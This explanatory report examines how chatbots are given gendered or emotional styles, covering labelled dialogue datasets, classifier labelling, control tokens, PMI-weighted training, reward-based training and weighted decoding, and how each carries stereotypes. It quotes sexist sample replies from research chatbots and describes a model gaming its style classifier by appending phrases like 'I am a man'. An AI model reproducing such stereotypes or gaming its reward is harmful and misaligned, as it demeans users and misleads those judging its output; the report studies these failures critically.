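# Gendered and emotional styles in chatbot replies: how they carry stereotypes and what reduces them

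## What it means to give a chatbot a gendered or emotional style

A chatbot is a program that replies to people in ordinary language. It nearly always runs on a large language model, which builds each reply one word or word-piece at a time. The same chatbot can sound blunt, gentle, cheerful or gloomy, or "like a man" or "like a woman". A gendered style is a way of writing or speaking that its designers expect people to recognise as male or female. An emotional style is one they expect people to recognise as expressing a feeling, such as happiness, sadness or anger.

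*Stylistic Dialogue Generation via Information-Guided Reinforcement Learning Strategy* (Su, Cai and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which someone suggests going out of town to relax at the weekend. The male-style reply is "That's great bro. I will go with my buddies together!" The female-style reply is "That's so sweet of you. I will bring my besties!"

The two replies differ mostly in manner. Both accept the plan and bring friends along. "Great" praises the plan, "so sweet of you" thanks the person who made it, and "buddies" and "besties" both mean close friends. But the wording also carries some assumptions about the people involved. "Bro" usually implies that the listener is a man, and "besties" suggests a circle of women, though nothing in the invitation points to either.

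In a more extreme example, Su and colleagues give "I had my breakfast with my boyfriend" as a desirable female-style reply to a question about what the speaker did in the morning. Only the mention of a boyfriend marks the reply as female. Su and colleagues define language style as any characteristic style of expression, but having a boyfriend is a fact about a person's life, and the reply includes it only because the requested style was "female".

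### How a style gets into a reply

A chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far. Conditioning makes it also depend on a style, such as a gender or an emotion. If x is the conversation and y a possible reply, the unconditioned model assigns the reply a probability p(y | x), and the conditioned model assigns it p(y | x, s), where s is the style. The obvious baseline for a conditioned model is the same model without s.

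The simplest way to specify a style is with a label, a short category such as "female" or "angry". In *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020) trained a model on dialogues with style labels appended, so that it could reply in any of 217 styles, including "Curious" and "Casual". A persona prompt is a written instruction that tells the model who to be, such as "You are a woman". It needs no extra training, so the model fills in the rest of the persona from what it has already learned.

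A steering vector works inside the model, without editing the text. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a steering vector is a direction in the space of those numbers. Adding it during generation strengthens a trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The activations h become h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Smith and colleagues tried a related method, in which a classifier (a model that assigns a category to a text) recalculates at every word how to shift the activations towards or away from a style. This gives fine control but is slow.

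None of these methods separates manner from assumption by itself. "Female" is one word, and the model has to get the rest from somewhere.

*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the gender a text is written as (speaker), written to (addressee) and written about (topic). In its example "Hey, John, I'm Jane!" the speaker is female and the addressee male. A sentence about a nurse who lost her keys has a female topic, whoever writes or reads it. In the weekend reply, the label set only the speaker's gender to male, but "bro" also implied a male addressee. If a test changes two of these genders at once, its results cannot show which one affected the output.

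### Why developers want styles, and what users can set

One reason to give a chatbot a style is engagement. Su and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Chinese technology company Tencent, write that users were notably more satisfied and kept talking for more rounds when a chatbot's style fitted its basic character. Smith and colleagues give consistency as the motive. A model trained on text from millions of people tends to shift between styles rather than sound like one person, and fixing its style is one way to prevent this.

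Companionship products combine the two motives, which critics dislike. Common Sense Media's *Grok by xAI*, a watchdog's review of Elon Musk's chatbot, describes the chatbot's companion characters as designed to hook users with notifications and gambling-like rewards. Anyone can see the notifications, but the claim that the design is meant to hook users is a judgement about intent.

According to OpenAI's own pages, ChatGPT users in late 2026 could choose a default tone or one of six personalities (Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical), but the menu had no gender options. OpenAI defines a personality as style and tone, with no effect on what the chatbot can do. *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes separate controls that turn warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji up or down. *ChatGPT Voice* describes the nine main voices by mood, such as "composed and direct" for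 Cove and "cheerful and candid" for Maple, and gives none of them a gender label.

These pages also show how hard it is to change a reply's style without changing its content. OpenAI says the lower warmth setting should make replies more neutral in tone but just as long and complete. Yet in its example of job interview tips, the warm version recommends "genuine curiosity about the team", while the cooler one recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. For a big presentation, the Friendly style suggests taking two slow breaths and finding a friendly face, while the Efficient style suggests picking one core message and repeating it. These are showcase replies on a help page, not measurements, but the advice differs between styles even though none of the replies mentions gender.

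Users of Alexa+, the current version of Amazon's voice assistant, choose its tone and its gender separately, the first through a style and the second through a voice. Amazon offers the styles Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy, each a combination of five qualities that include humour, directness and "emotional openness". GeekWire's *Pick Alexa's personality* reported that the Brief style answers "All systems operational" when asked how it is going. ArcaMax describes eight voices, four feminine and four masculine, with a default that seems to be "Feminine 1, upbeat". Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses* says an enhanced version of the original Alexa voice is available as "Feminine 2, relaxed". Users can pair any style with any voice, so a sweet Alexa need not sound like a woman, although Amazon's announcement still refers to "her capabilities".

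Apple and Google avoid the labels. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 lists options for variation, voice and, in the newest version of the assistant Siri, pace and expressivity. In Google's *Change Gemini's voice*, the user swipes through voices and listens to them.

The companion app Replika goes furthest. According to Replika, users choose the chatbot's gender in its profile, and the app also asks for their own gender and remembers it. It therefore stores both a speaker gender and an addressee gender. Replika also says that changing the chatbot's gender leaves its memories and the conversation history intact. In principle, this is close to a counterfactual swap, a comparison in which only the gender changes.

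### How differently men and women actually talk

Women talk slightly differently from men on average, and this is one defence of giving a chatbot a "female" style. But a gender stereotype is a generalisation about men or women that someone applies to an individual without evidence about that individual, so a stereotype can be based on a true average. How far the average difference can justify a "female" style depends partly on how large it is.

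Leaper and Ayres (2007), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Variations in Adults' Language Use*, pooled several decades of studies. They measured each difference between women and men with Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among individuals). A d below 0.2 is negligible by convention, and it means the two groups overlap by more than 85%.

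All three of their averages fall below that line. Men talked slightly more than women (d = 0.14, from 70 samples). Women used slightly more affiliative speech, such as support and agreement (d = 0.12, from 54 samples), and men used slightly more assertive speech, such as giving information or disagreeing (d = 0.09, from 50 samples). If both groups follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.12 means that a randomly chosen woman would be more affiliative than a randomly chosen man about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

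The differences also vary widely around these averages. The gap in affiliative speech rose to 0.33 in same-gender groups and nearly disappeared in mixed groups (0.01). Men were more assertive than women in discussions of impersonal topics (0.48, though from only two samples), while women were more assertive in activities with children (0.28, from six samples). Studies published up to 1985 found a larger affiliative gap (0.20) than later ones (0.06). Most participants were middle-class European Americans, so the findings are a narrow basis for a chatbot with users around the world.

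Which gender appears to talk more can depend on a study's method. In *Are Women Really (Not) More Talkative Than Men?*, Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025) used 631,030 short audio recordings from the daily lives of 2,197 people and estimated that women spoke 1,073 more words a day than men (d = 0.13). Leaper and Ayres had found that men talked more, but mostly in university laboratories and often in mixed-gender company. Individuals in the newer study spoke anywhere from under 100 to over 120,000 words a day, so the gender difference is tiny compared with the variation between people. It reached d = 0.32 only in early and middle adulthood. Tidwell told PsyPost, in *Do women really talk more than men?*, that the stereotype of far more talkative women is overstated and probably depends on context.

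*Meta-Analyses of Gender Effects on Conversational Interruption*, which covers 43 studies, found that men interrupt slightly more than women (effect size 0.15), with a larger difference for intrusive interruptions (0.33). *Gender Differences in Language Use (2008)*, which analyzed more than 14,000 text files, found that women used more words about psychological and social processes, while men referred more to objects and impersonal topics.

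A difference of 53 in 100 can't be seen in a single chat message. For users to notice a gendered style within a line or two, the designer has to make it much stronger than the real average difference, with cues such as "bro", "besties" or a mention of a boyfriend at breakfast.

### The harm alleged

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, made the best-known complaint in 2019, in a report on voice assistants called *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title was Siri's stock answer to a user who called it a bitch, and that answer stayed in place from 2011 to April 2019, according to HuffPost UK's *People Are Asking Alexa Depressingly Sexist Questions*. UNESCO argued that a female voice on an obedient machine presents women as "obliging, docile and eager-to-please helpers" (quoted in Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases*) and helps to normalise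 verbal abuse. It blamed the near-absence of women from the technical teams, according to UN News' *Are robots sexist?* It also asked companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore "genderless" voices, according to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*. Amazon later gave Alexa its first masculine voice, according to Android Central's *Amazon's Alexa finally gets its first male voice option*, though the default still appears to be feminine. UNESCO's complaint is that assistants display a stereotype and that people who hear it come to hold it more firmly. Siri's old answer is good evidence that assistants display the stereotype, but only experiments on listeners can settle whether hearing it changes their minds.

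### Four yardsticks for bias

People who call a chatbot's output biased may mean quite different things, and at least four yardsticks are in use.

Equal output means that the two genders get the same thing. Dinan and colleagues use bias in roughly this sense. They write that in an ideal world, texts about men and women would differ little apart from explicitly gendered words such as names and pronouns, and a classifier could only guess the gender from the remaining words. To find the differences, they divide a word's frequency in texts about one gender by its frequency overall. In Wikipedia biographies, "cooking" and "kissing" are relatively more common in texts about women, and "finance" and "presiding" in texts about men. The measure is easy to compute and needs no outside data, but it counts every gap as bias, including gaps that reflect how people really live. Dinan and colleagues specify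 that by bias they mean a statistical difference, not necessarily an objectionable one.

Judging a model by whether it agrees with what men and women themselves report allows for real differences. If women report more sadness than men at some event, a model that reproduces the gap meets this standard. But the standard requires a survey, and men who have learned not to admit sadness will under-report it, so a model will score better if it reproduces their under-reporting.

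Comparing a model's replies with and without a label or persona prompt isolates what the conditioning adds. This can show that the conditioning adds bias, but not that the model is unbiased, because the comparison counts any bias the model already had as zero.

In human judgement, people read the replies and decide what style they have. Readers can spot cues that a count of emotion words would miss, such as a mention of a boyfriend at breakfast. They also bring their own ideas about gender. Su and colleagues, for example, had no rigorous guideline, so they let annotators label replies as male or female by their own understanding.

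An invented example shows how far these can disagree. Suppose a tester describes 100 events to a chatbot and asks which emotion each would provoke, much as published studies of emotion attribution do. The chatbot answers "anger" 60 times with a male persona, 40 times with a female persona, and 60 times with no persona. Real men and women both report anger for 50 of the same events.

| Persona | "Anger" in 100 events | Against self-reports (50) | Against the unconditioned model (60) |
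|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 60 | +10 | 0 |
| Female | 40 | −10 | −20 |

Testing for equal output shows a gap of 20 between the personas but not which of them is off. Compared with the self-reports, both are wrong by the same amount, with too much anger for men and too little for women. Compared with the unconditioned model, only the female persona appears to be wrong. The male persona appears accurate in that comparison only because the model already overstates anger by 10 without a persona.

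The numbers do not determine what human judges would conclude. A reader may find nothing odd in a single answer where a woman is sad at losing a promotion, but may well see the pattern when reading all 200 answers side by side.

The choice of comparison also decides what counts as a repair. If the female persona rises to 60, the two personas match each other and the unconditioned model, but both overstate anger relative to the self-reports. If both personas move to 50, they match the self-reports but sit 10 below the unconditioned model. A tester who compares them only with the unconditioned model would see the female persona improve from 20 below to 10 below, and would report a new distortion in the male persona, which started with none. Even a matching total of 50 may be wrong, because the model could assign anger to 50 events when people felt it at the other 50.

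## How dialogue data gets its gender and emotion labels

A model that takes a style label as input has to learn from replies that are already labeled, for example as "female" or "angry". Labeling millions of replies by hand costs too much, so people usually label a few thousand and train a classifier on those to label the rest.

### Which replies count as "female"

Su and colleagues, who came up with the "bro" and "besties" replies, built what they believe was the first dataset for generating gendered dialogue. They collected 200,000 pairs of a message and a reply from Douban, a Chinese social network popular for film and book reviews. Women wrote half of the replies and men wrote the other half, and each reply's gender label is the gender of its writer.

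Su and colleagues hired six annotators, three women and three men, to label the replies instead of using the writer's gender. The annotators marked a reply "female" if a man would be very unlikely to say it, "male" if a woman would be very unlikely to say it, and "neutral" otherwise. Su and colleagues kept a reply only if at least five of the six agreed. This gave them 5,184 male and 10,710 female replies, about 8% of the 200,000. For the other 92%, the annotators either saw nothing gendered or failed to agree.

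This rule discards nearly all of the real difference between how men and women speak. Women's speech is slightly more supportive on average, but a supportive reply should fail the test because plenty of men would say it too. A reply passes if the annotators believe the other gender would hardly ever say it, so the rule selects replies that match their beliefs about gender.

Some replies can be labelled by gender without relying on a stereotype. *Prototype-to-Style* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a "female" reply in which the speaker says she is a 17-year-old girl, which is a fact about her and not a style. In the paper's "male" example, the speaker calls himself a gentleman and lets the other person go first, which brings in an idea of how men ought to behave. Neither example is much evidence of how most women or men write.

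The group's two papers also describe the annotation differently. *Prototype-to-Style* describes the 200,000 pairs as a random sample from four Chinese platforms, labeled by five annotators, four of whom had to agree. Both papers report the same counts of male and female replies, so this is almost certainly the same dataset and at least one of the descriptions is wrong. Requiring four of five annotators to agree is about as strict as requiring five of six, but the difference in sampling matters more because the dataset has twice as many female replies as male ones. If women wrote exactly half of the original replies, then either women write more obviously gendered replies or the annotators were quicker to label replies as female. If the sample was random, it may have included more women.

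Using the writer's own gender is a real alternative. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Dialogue Generation with Diversified Traits*, collected 20.83 million conversations from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, and took each speaker's gender from the user's profile. Chen, Zheng and Du (2020), in *Listener's Social Identity Matters in Personalised Response Generation*, then trained classifiers to guess gender from these replies. Signs of gender were so sparse that they pooled 20 replies by people of the same gender for each guess. With 20 replies, the classifiers reached an F1 of 0.85. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the true cases a classifier finds with how many of its finds are correct.)

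The words that suggested a user was a woman included celebrities' names, "make up", "skirt" and strings of tildes. For men they included Huawei, Apple and "game". These words come from what men and women on Weibo wrote, though they still reflect stereotypes. Chen and colleagues also warn that most of the users were young and that the topics may have changed since 2018. The pattern appears only across many replies. Su and colleagues' annotators had to find gender in a single reply, so they could only pick unusual ones.

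### How a classifier multiplies the labels

Su and colleagues added 15,000 random neutral replies to the gendered ones and trained a classifier, a Chinese version of the language model BERT, on the combined set. The classifier was 91.7% accurate. They then ran it on more than 4.5 million pairs.

| Label | Replies labelled by people | Replies labelled by the classifier | Share of the classifier's labels |
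|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 5,184 | 68,350 | 1.49% |
| Female | 10,710 | 206,654 | 4.51% |
| Neutral | 15,000 | 4,304,708 | 94.00% |

For every gendered reply that people had labelled, the classifier produced about 17 more.

The classifier's 91.7% accuracy may overstate how reliable its gendered labels are, because about half of the hand-labelled set was neutral, compared with nearly all of the larger one. If the classifier wrongly marked 2% of neutral replies as male or female, that would be about 86,000 replies, nearly a third of everything it labelled as gendered. The true rate could be higher or lower, since the accuracy figure combines all three labels.

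Requiring annotators to agree filters out random errors and personal quirks, but it keeps the stereotypes they share. Suppose one of six annotators labels a reply about babies "female" because they think only women talk about babies. The other five outvote that annotator, and the reply is dropped. If all six think so, the reply stays in, and the classifier learns that talk of babies means "female". It then applies that label to every such reply among the millions, whoever wrote it. Testing the classifier's accuracy won't reveal the problem, because the correct answers come from the same annotators, so a classifier that has picked up their stereotype scores better than one that hasn't.

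Other projects have also used the labels. Tencent AI Lab lists the dataset on its website for other researchers. In *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2023) used it to train a new classifier (94.98% accurate), which labelled about 358,000 utterances from a different Chinese dataset. They trained a chatbot on most of these utterances and used the same classifier to check whether its replies had the right gender, so the judgement of a handful of annotators affected both the chatbot's training and its score.

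Zhang and colleagues noticed stereotypes in the chatbot's replies. In their ethics statement, they suggest that the original labels were biased and that the classifier passed the bias on. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The chatbot's underlying language model could have picked up the same stereotypes from its earlier training text.

### Where the emotion labels come from

Emotion labels have a similar history, and surprisingly little of the text comes from people having a feeling and talking about it.

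*DailyDialog* (2017) is a set of English conversations that people wrote for language learners. Its annotators gave each utterance one of seven labels, which were the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman considers universal (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and a category for everything else. They agreed 78.9% of the time. But 83.1% of the utterances carry the label "no emotion", according to *Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2022). Two annotators who each assigned that label at random to 83.1% of utterances would both choose it for 69% of them. If the 78.9% is a plain percentage of matching labels, it is weak evidence that the annotators could tell one emotion from another.

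*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, in which the emotion label came before the text. A paid worker received one of 32 emotions, described a situation that matched it, and then talked about the situation with another worker. Two other popular sets, MELD and EmoryNLP, consist of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, so their emotions are those that scriptwriters gave to male and female characters. *Self-EmoQ* (2026), which describes a system for emotional speech, still uses both, along with DailyDialog and about 12 hours of recorded two-person conversations.

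The larger sets rely on classifiers again. *Fine-grained Emotion and Intent Learning in Movie Dialogues* (2020) describes one million conversations from film subtitles. According to the review *Empathetic Conversational Systems* (2022), people labelled about 9,000 of them and the rest were labelled automatically. For *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* (2021), researchers trained a classifier with 41 categories and 65.88% accuracy, then used it to pick the million most emotional conversations from a subtitle collection. This selection favours extreme cases, as the annotators' rule for gender does.

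*Emotional Chatting Machine* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known Chinese dataset. Zhou and colleagues started with 23,105 hand-labelled Weibo sentences from a research competition and dropped fear and surprise because they were rare, so a chatbot trained on the data has no label for sounding afraid. Their best classifier, which was 62.3% accurate on test sentences, labelled about 4.4 million replies. If it was equally accurate on the replies, more than a third of those labels are wrong. They acknowledged that the labels were noisy but considered them good enough for training, and left the effect of the errors to future work. Su and colleagues later used the same data for their emotional styles.

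Even a perfect classifier would only reproduce what the annotators thought they saw. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to upload their own posts and mark the emotions in them, then had other people and five language models guess those emotions. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached an F1 of 0.32, other strangers 0.28, and the models 0.40. Readers did best when the emotion was explicit, as when a joyful post contained the word "happy". One writer marked a post introducing a pet dove with love, excitement and optimism, and readers did badly on posts like it. A dataset labeled by readers will therefore mostly record emotion that people spell out.

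### Men's emotions are easier to miss

If men spell out their feelings less often than women, classifiers should miss more of men's feelings. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, using 1,711,514 English posts from TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. The posts came from 146,883 users who gave their gender as male or female. The researchers treated the writer's own tag, one of 16, as the correct label.

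They tested nine conventional models, three of which look up words in emotion dictionaries, and nine large language models of up to 30 billion parameters. They reduced every answer to positive, negative or neutral and counted two kinds of error: confusing positive with negative, and calling an emotional post neutral.

The conventional models got the sign wrong more often for men in almost every comparison. The difference was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons by sentiment, 43 of 45 by emotion, and 115 of 144 by mood tag. No comparison showed significantly more errors for women. The language models all showed the same pattern, but Smirnov and colleagues had not included them in their preregistered plan and call those results exploratory.

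To measure the size of the gap, they asked how much more emotion a classifier would find in a group of women than in an equally emotional group of men. If it misses a share e of the women's posts and e + Δ of the men's, the women appear more emotional by

(1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1.

A classifier that misses 30% of women's posts and 37% of men's would make women look 11% more emotional (0.70 / 0.63 = 1.11). The average across models was 24% for "excited", 17% for "furious", 16% for "lonely", 9% for "sad", 5% for "angry" and 4% for "annoyed". The result for "furious" doesn't fit the stereotype, which predicts that classifiers would catch men's anger and miss their sadness. The test also can't show whether a model mistakes a man's sadness for anger, since both count as negative.

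Human annotators also misjudge men's emotions more often than women's. Smirnov and colleagues looked at 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events with the emotion word removed. Annotators guessed the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. Models may learn this gap from human labels, but the dictionary methods, which never learn from labelled posts, show it too. This suggests that part of the gap comes from how men write. Smirnov and colleagues leave the cause open. Their data is in English and from a single platform, and they did not test the largest commercial models.

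They did not test chatbots either, so we can only infer the effect on a chatbot. Suppose men and women each write 1,000 lonely replies and a classifier correctly labels 600 of the women's. With a gap of 16%, it would correctly label about 520 of the men's. Women would have written 54% of the replies labelled "lonely", though they wrote only half of the lonely replies. A chatbot trained on these labels would learn to sound lonely slightly more from women than from men, and some of the ways men express loneliness would be labelled "neutral". The shift is probably too small to notice in a single reply.

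The loss of understated replies may matter more, because a chatbot trained on these labels would tend to state emotions outright. If its developers also used the labeling classifier to grade it, as Zhou and colleagues did, a quietly sad reply would count as a failure.

The effect of giving a chatbot both a gender label and an emotion label is harder to predict. In data like Zhang and colleagues', a classifier labels a reply "male" if it sounds male, whoever wrote it. So the gap that Smirnov and colleagues found would carry over only to the extent that male-sounding replies resemble what men write.

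### Does a style have to be recognisable?

A good reason to base labels on readers' impressions is that users are supposed to notice a reply's style. A "sad" reply that nobody recognises as sad has failed, whatever its writer felt. Labels based on the writer's feelings or gender would add to the training data replies whose style users couldn't detect.

This mostly works for emotions, but not when the same labels train a system to recognise how a user feels, because the labels must then match what the user actually feels.

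For gender, the defence doesn't fit the rule that Su and colleagues used. Readers can recognise a reply as female if they can tell that it is meant to sound female, but under the rule it counts as female only if a man would be very unlikely to say it, which is much stricter. Many readers may hear "That's so sweet of you" as feminine, but men do say it, so a careful annotator should mark it neutral. "I had my breakfast with my boyfriend" easily counts as female if the annotator overlooks gay men. The rule therefore tends to exclude differences in manner, which a designer could defend as style, and keep facts about the speaker's life.

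It also rests on a claim that Su and colleagues could have checked. If they knew the gender of every writer, as their first paper implies, they could have counted how many of the "female" replies came from men. A high count would have shown that the label means "sounds female to these annotators", and that men say such things more often than the annotators thought. The replies would still have been just as recognisable, since at least five of six annotators had agreed on them.

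## How a style label changes the words a chatbot chooses

A language model writes by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picking one of the more likely words. A label such as "female" affects the reply only if it changes those probabilities. Researchers use labels to change them in four main ways: putting the label in the model's input, giving certain words extra weight in training, rewarding replies that a classifier recognises as matching the label, and multiplying the probabilities by a classifier's scores as the model writes.

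### Control tokens

A control token is a symbol that developers add to a model's input during training so that they can later use it to get text with a chosen property. *CTRL* (2019) describes a language model that always uses such a token, called a code. Each training text starts with a code, so the code can influence even the first word the model writes. The model learns what a code means only from the text that tends to follow it. If replies labelled "female" mention boyfriends more often than other replies do, the model learns to mention boyfriends more often when given that label.

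A label can also vary in strength. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, trained a politeness classifier, used it to score the replies in a collection of film dialogue, and scaled a politeness label by each reply's score. People rated the chatbot's replies from 1 (rude) to 5 (polite), and the average was 3.70 at the top setting, 3.15 in the middle and 1.19 at the bottom. In an earlier version with three separate labels, ratings hardly differed between the rude label (2.93) and the neutral one (3.09).

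The labels don't have to be very accurate. Smith and colleagues, whose chatbot could reply in 217 styles, trained a classifier on conversations in which people had written in an assigned style. It picked the right style 13% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. They still used it to label four sets of dialogue, then trained a chatbot on the result. People talked to the chatbot, which had been assigned one of ten common styles, and had to pick the style from five options. They were right 41% of the time when every training example had a label, and 14% of the time when none did. Random labeling errors probably cancel out over many examples, while consistent associations survive, including any stereotypes the classifier has learned.

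Smith and colleagues say their chatbot learned a mixture of persona traits, moods, tones and word choices. In one sample, the chatbot replies about studying English in the "Rustic" style and adds that it grew up in the south. In another, it replies about Bach in the "Businesslike" style and ends by saying that it works at a bakery. The list of styles also includes "Boyish" and "Maternal", both classed as "neutral", so a developer can introduce gender without using a gender label.

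### What word lists miss

One way to label text by gender is to count gendered words such as "sister" and "brother". Dinan and colleagues used control tokens to find out how much this method misses.

The researchers first trained a classifier to predict the gender of the speaker, the addressee and the topic separately, using eight datasets that included Wikipedia biographies, restaurant reviews and film subtitles. To test it, they asked crowdworkers to rewrite lines of conversation so that most people would guess the gender. The classifier was right 78% of the time for addressees, 72% for speakers and 63% for topics. A version trained only on topic gender did better on topics (70%) but was right only 44% of the time on addressees, so the three show up differently in text. The test contains stereotypes, though. For example, one worker made a chef sound male by writing that he also plays in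 the NFL.

Dinan and colleagues then used the classifier to label 250,000 Reddit comments, and trained one chatbot for each kind of gender, placing the label in front of every comment. For comparison, they trained another chatbot with labels based on word lists. They generated 1,000 replies at each setting and counted how often the listed words appeared.

| What the label describes | Gendered words (female setting) | Of these, masculine | Gendered words (male setting) | Of these, masculine |
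|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker gender | 227 | 51% | 402 | 72% |
| Addressee gender | 246 | 48% | 372 | 75% |
| Topic gender | 1,151 | 20% | 800 | 92% |
| Word-list count | 1,158 | 18% | 1,459 | 95% |

Counting gendered words is a poor way to measure speaker gender, though it works well for topic gender because people who talk about a woman tend to write "she" and "her". When the chatbot wrote as a woman, it used masculine and feminine words about equally, so its replies would look balanced by word count, yet one begins "Awwww, that sounds wonderful". When it wrote as a man, it produced "You can do it bro!" These two replies answer different messages, and no human raters judged how male or female the replies sounded, so the evidence for a gendered style beyond the word lists comes partly from a handful of examples.

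Some replies are openly sexist. One message asked whether being vegan means not wanting to be a superhero. With topic gender set to female, the chatbot answered that "she" is a girl and can't be a superhero. When another message suggested making friends at a club or a job, it replied that the problem is that she's a girl, so there aren't many opportunities. Neither message mentioned a woman. The label led the chatbot to bring one up, and the sexist content came from the training text.

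### Extra weight for "stylistic" words

With a control token, the model has to work out for itself which words express a style. In *Prototype-to-Style*, Su and colleagues picked out those words in advance and gave them extra weight in training. They used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often a word x and a style s occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x; s) = log [ p(x, s) / (p(x) p(s)) ]

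Here p(x) is how common the word is, p(s) is how common the style is, and p(x, s) is how often they occur together. PMI is zero if the word and the style are unrelated. A word counts as stylistic if its PMI is at least three quarters of the highest PMI of any word for that style.

This sounds strict, but it lets in many words that mostly appear elsewhere. PMI can also be written as log [ p(s | x) / p(s) ], where p(s | x) is the share of the word's appearances that are in style s. If some word appears only in style s, its share is 1 and its PMI is −log p(s), the highest possible. Another word then passes if

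log p(s | x) − log p(s) ≥ −¾ log p(s),

which simplifies to p(s | x) ≥ p(s)^(1/4).

In the gender dataset, 1.49% of replies are labelled male and 4.51% female. The fourth roots of these shares are about 0.35 and 0.46, so a word can count as male even if 65% of its appearances are in female or neutral replies. Such a word is still strongly associated with the male label, at about 23 times the base rate. If no word appears only in one style, the threshold is even lower.

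PMI also doesn't distinguish words that convey manner from words that state facts. In the weekend example from the start of this report, it picks out "great", "bro" and "buddies". In an example from the group's paper on reinforcement learning, Su and colleagues treat "husband" and "his" as stylistic words.

During ordinary training, the penalty for each correct word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. *Prototype-to-Style* multiplies this penalty by 1.2 for stylistic words, so the penalty for "bro" is 20% larger than for "weekend" when the model gives both words the same probability. To write a reply, the system finds an existing human reply to a similar message, blanks out the stylistic words, and gives the remaining words to the model along with the style label. The model may then rewrite the remaining words.

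Five annotators rated the replies from 1 to 5 for quality and for style, where a style score of 3 means no obvious style. The male replies scored 3.48 for quality and 3.75 for style, and the female replies scored 3.42 and 3.64. A similar model without style control averaged 3.32 for quality and 3.05 for style, so adding a style did not lower quality.

The sample replies are less reassuring. Someone writes that they aren't tired, because everything is for money, and the system retrieves an old reply saying that people want higher salaries. With the male label, the chatbot demands a raise for "your bro". With the female label, it hopes that "our boyfriends" get higher salaries. In another pair, the reply with the male label mentions nightmares, and the one with the female label adds that they come in the days before her period. Both pairs are close to counterfactual swaps, since the message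 and the retrieved reply stay the same and only the label changes. Su and colleagues chose these examples to show the system working, so we can't tell from them how often such differences occur. A rater asked only about quality and style has no reason to mark these replies down.

### Rewarding replies that a classifier recognises

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole reply, a classifier scores its style, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Niu and Bansal used this for politeness by adding a second term to the ordinary training loss:

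L = −(R − b) × Σ log p(word)

R is the classifier's probability that the reply is polite, b is a fixed baseline of 0.5, and the sum covers all the words in the reply. Training raises the probability of those words if R is above b and lowers it if R is below b.

They preferred a reward to a label for two reasons. A label uses the classifier only once, to sort the training data, whereas a reward uses it throughout training. A reward also avoids forcing politeness where it would be odd, as in an answer to "What's your name?" With the reward, politeness rose from 3.11 to 3.50 on the five-point scale, and quality didn't suffer.

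Su and colleagues' attempt to train a chatbot to sound male or female went wrong. When they rewarded it for sounding female, it answered a question about its morning by saying that it went to school, then added "I like him. I like him." When they rewarded it for sounding male, it added "I am a man". The model can't explore all the possible replies, so training reinforces the few common phrases that happen to score well. A short phrase that fits after any message earns the reward easily.

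Their remedy uses the same PMI threshold. During training, the model must keep the neutral words of a real reply and can try other words only in place of the stylistic ones. Given "My husband and his friends" and a male target, it should learn to write "My wife and her friends". Annotators rated the results on the same two five-point scales.

| Model | Quality (female) | Style (female) | Quality (male) | Style (male) |
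|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style control | 3.24 | 3.03 | 3.13 | 2.99 |
| Classifier reward alone | 2.33 | 3.63 | 2.31 | 4.58 |
| Classifier reward, neutral words kept | 2.99 | 3.64 | 3.02 | 4.03 |

Keeping the neutral words recovered most of the lost quality. Choosing the positions by pointwise mutual information (PMI) mattered mainly for the male style, whose score fell to 3.25 when the model could vary words at random positions instead. The female style's score hardly changed (3.60).

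The model that used tricks like "I am a man" got the highest style score in the table, 4.58, because human raters saw a strong male style in its replies. Only their quality ratings revealed the problem, so a developer who checked style alone would have chosen the worst chatbot.

The remedy makes the replies more fluent but doesn't remove their assumptions about gender. In its model reply, a man has a wife, and one of its actual female replies, to someone who gets up at five, is "I am a woman who never gets up late." The reward is also highest when the classifier is most confident, and the classifier was trained on replies that annotators thought the other gender would hardly ever write. Training therefore pushes the chatbot towards the most stereotyped replies that still fit the sentence.

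### Weighted decoding

Weighted decoding adjusts the probabilities at the moment of writing. At each step, it multiplies the language model's probability for a word by a classifier's score:

P(word | context, label) ∝ P(word | context) × P(label | word)^α

P(label | word) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply will fit the label if this word comes next. In practice, the estimate also depends on the earlier words. The exponent α sets how strongly the label affects the choice of word. At α = 0 the label has no effect, and at α = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule.

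In an invented example, a chatbot about to name the speaker's job gives "soldier" a probability of 0.02 and "teacher" 0.04. The classifier's male scores are 0.9 for "soldier" and 0.45 for "teacher". With a male label and α = 1, multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.018 for both words, so they become equally likely. At α = 2, squaring the scores first gives products of 0.0162 and 0.0081, which makes "soldier" twice as likely as "teacher". If the female scores are 0.1 and 0.55, a female label at α = 1 makes "teacher" 11 times as likely as "soldier". The formula works the same way for a job as for a word like "bro".

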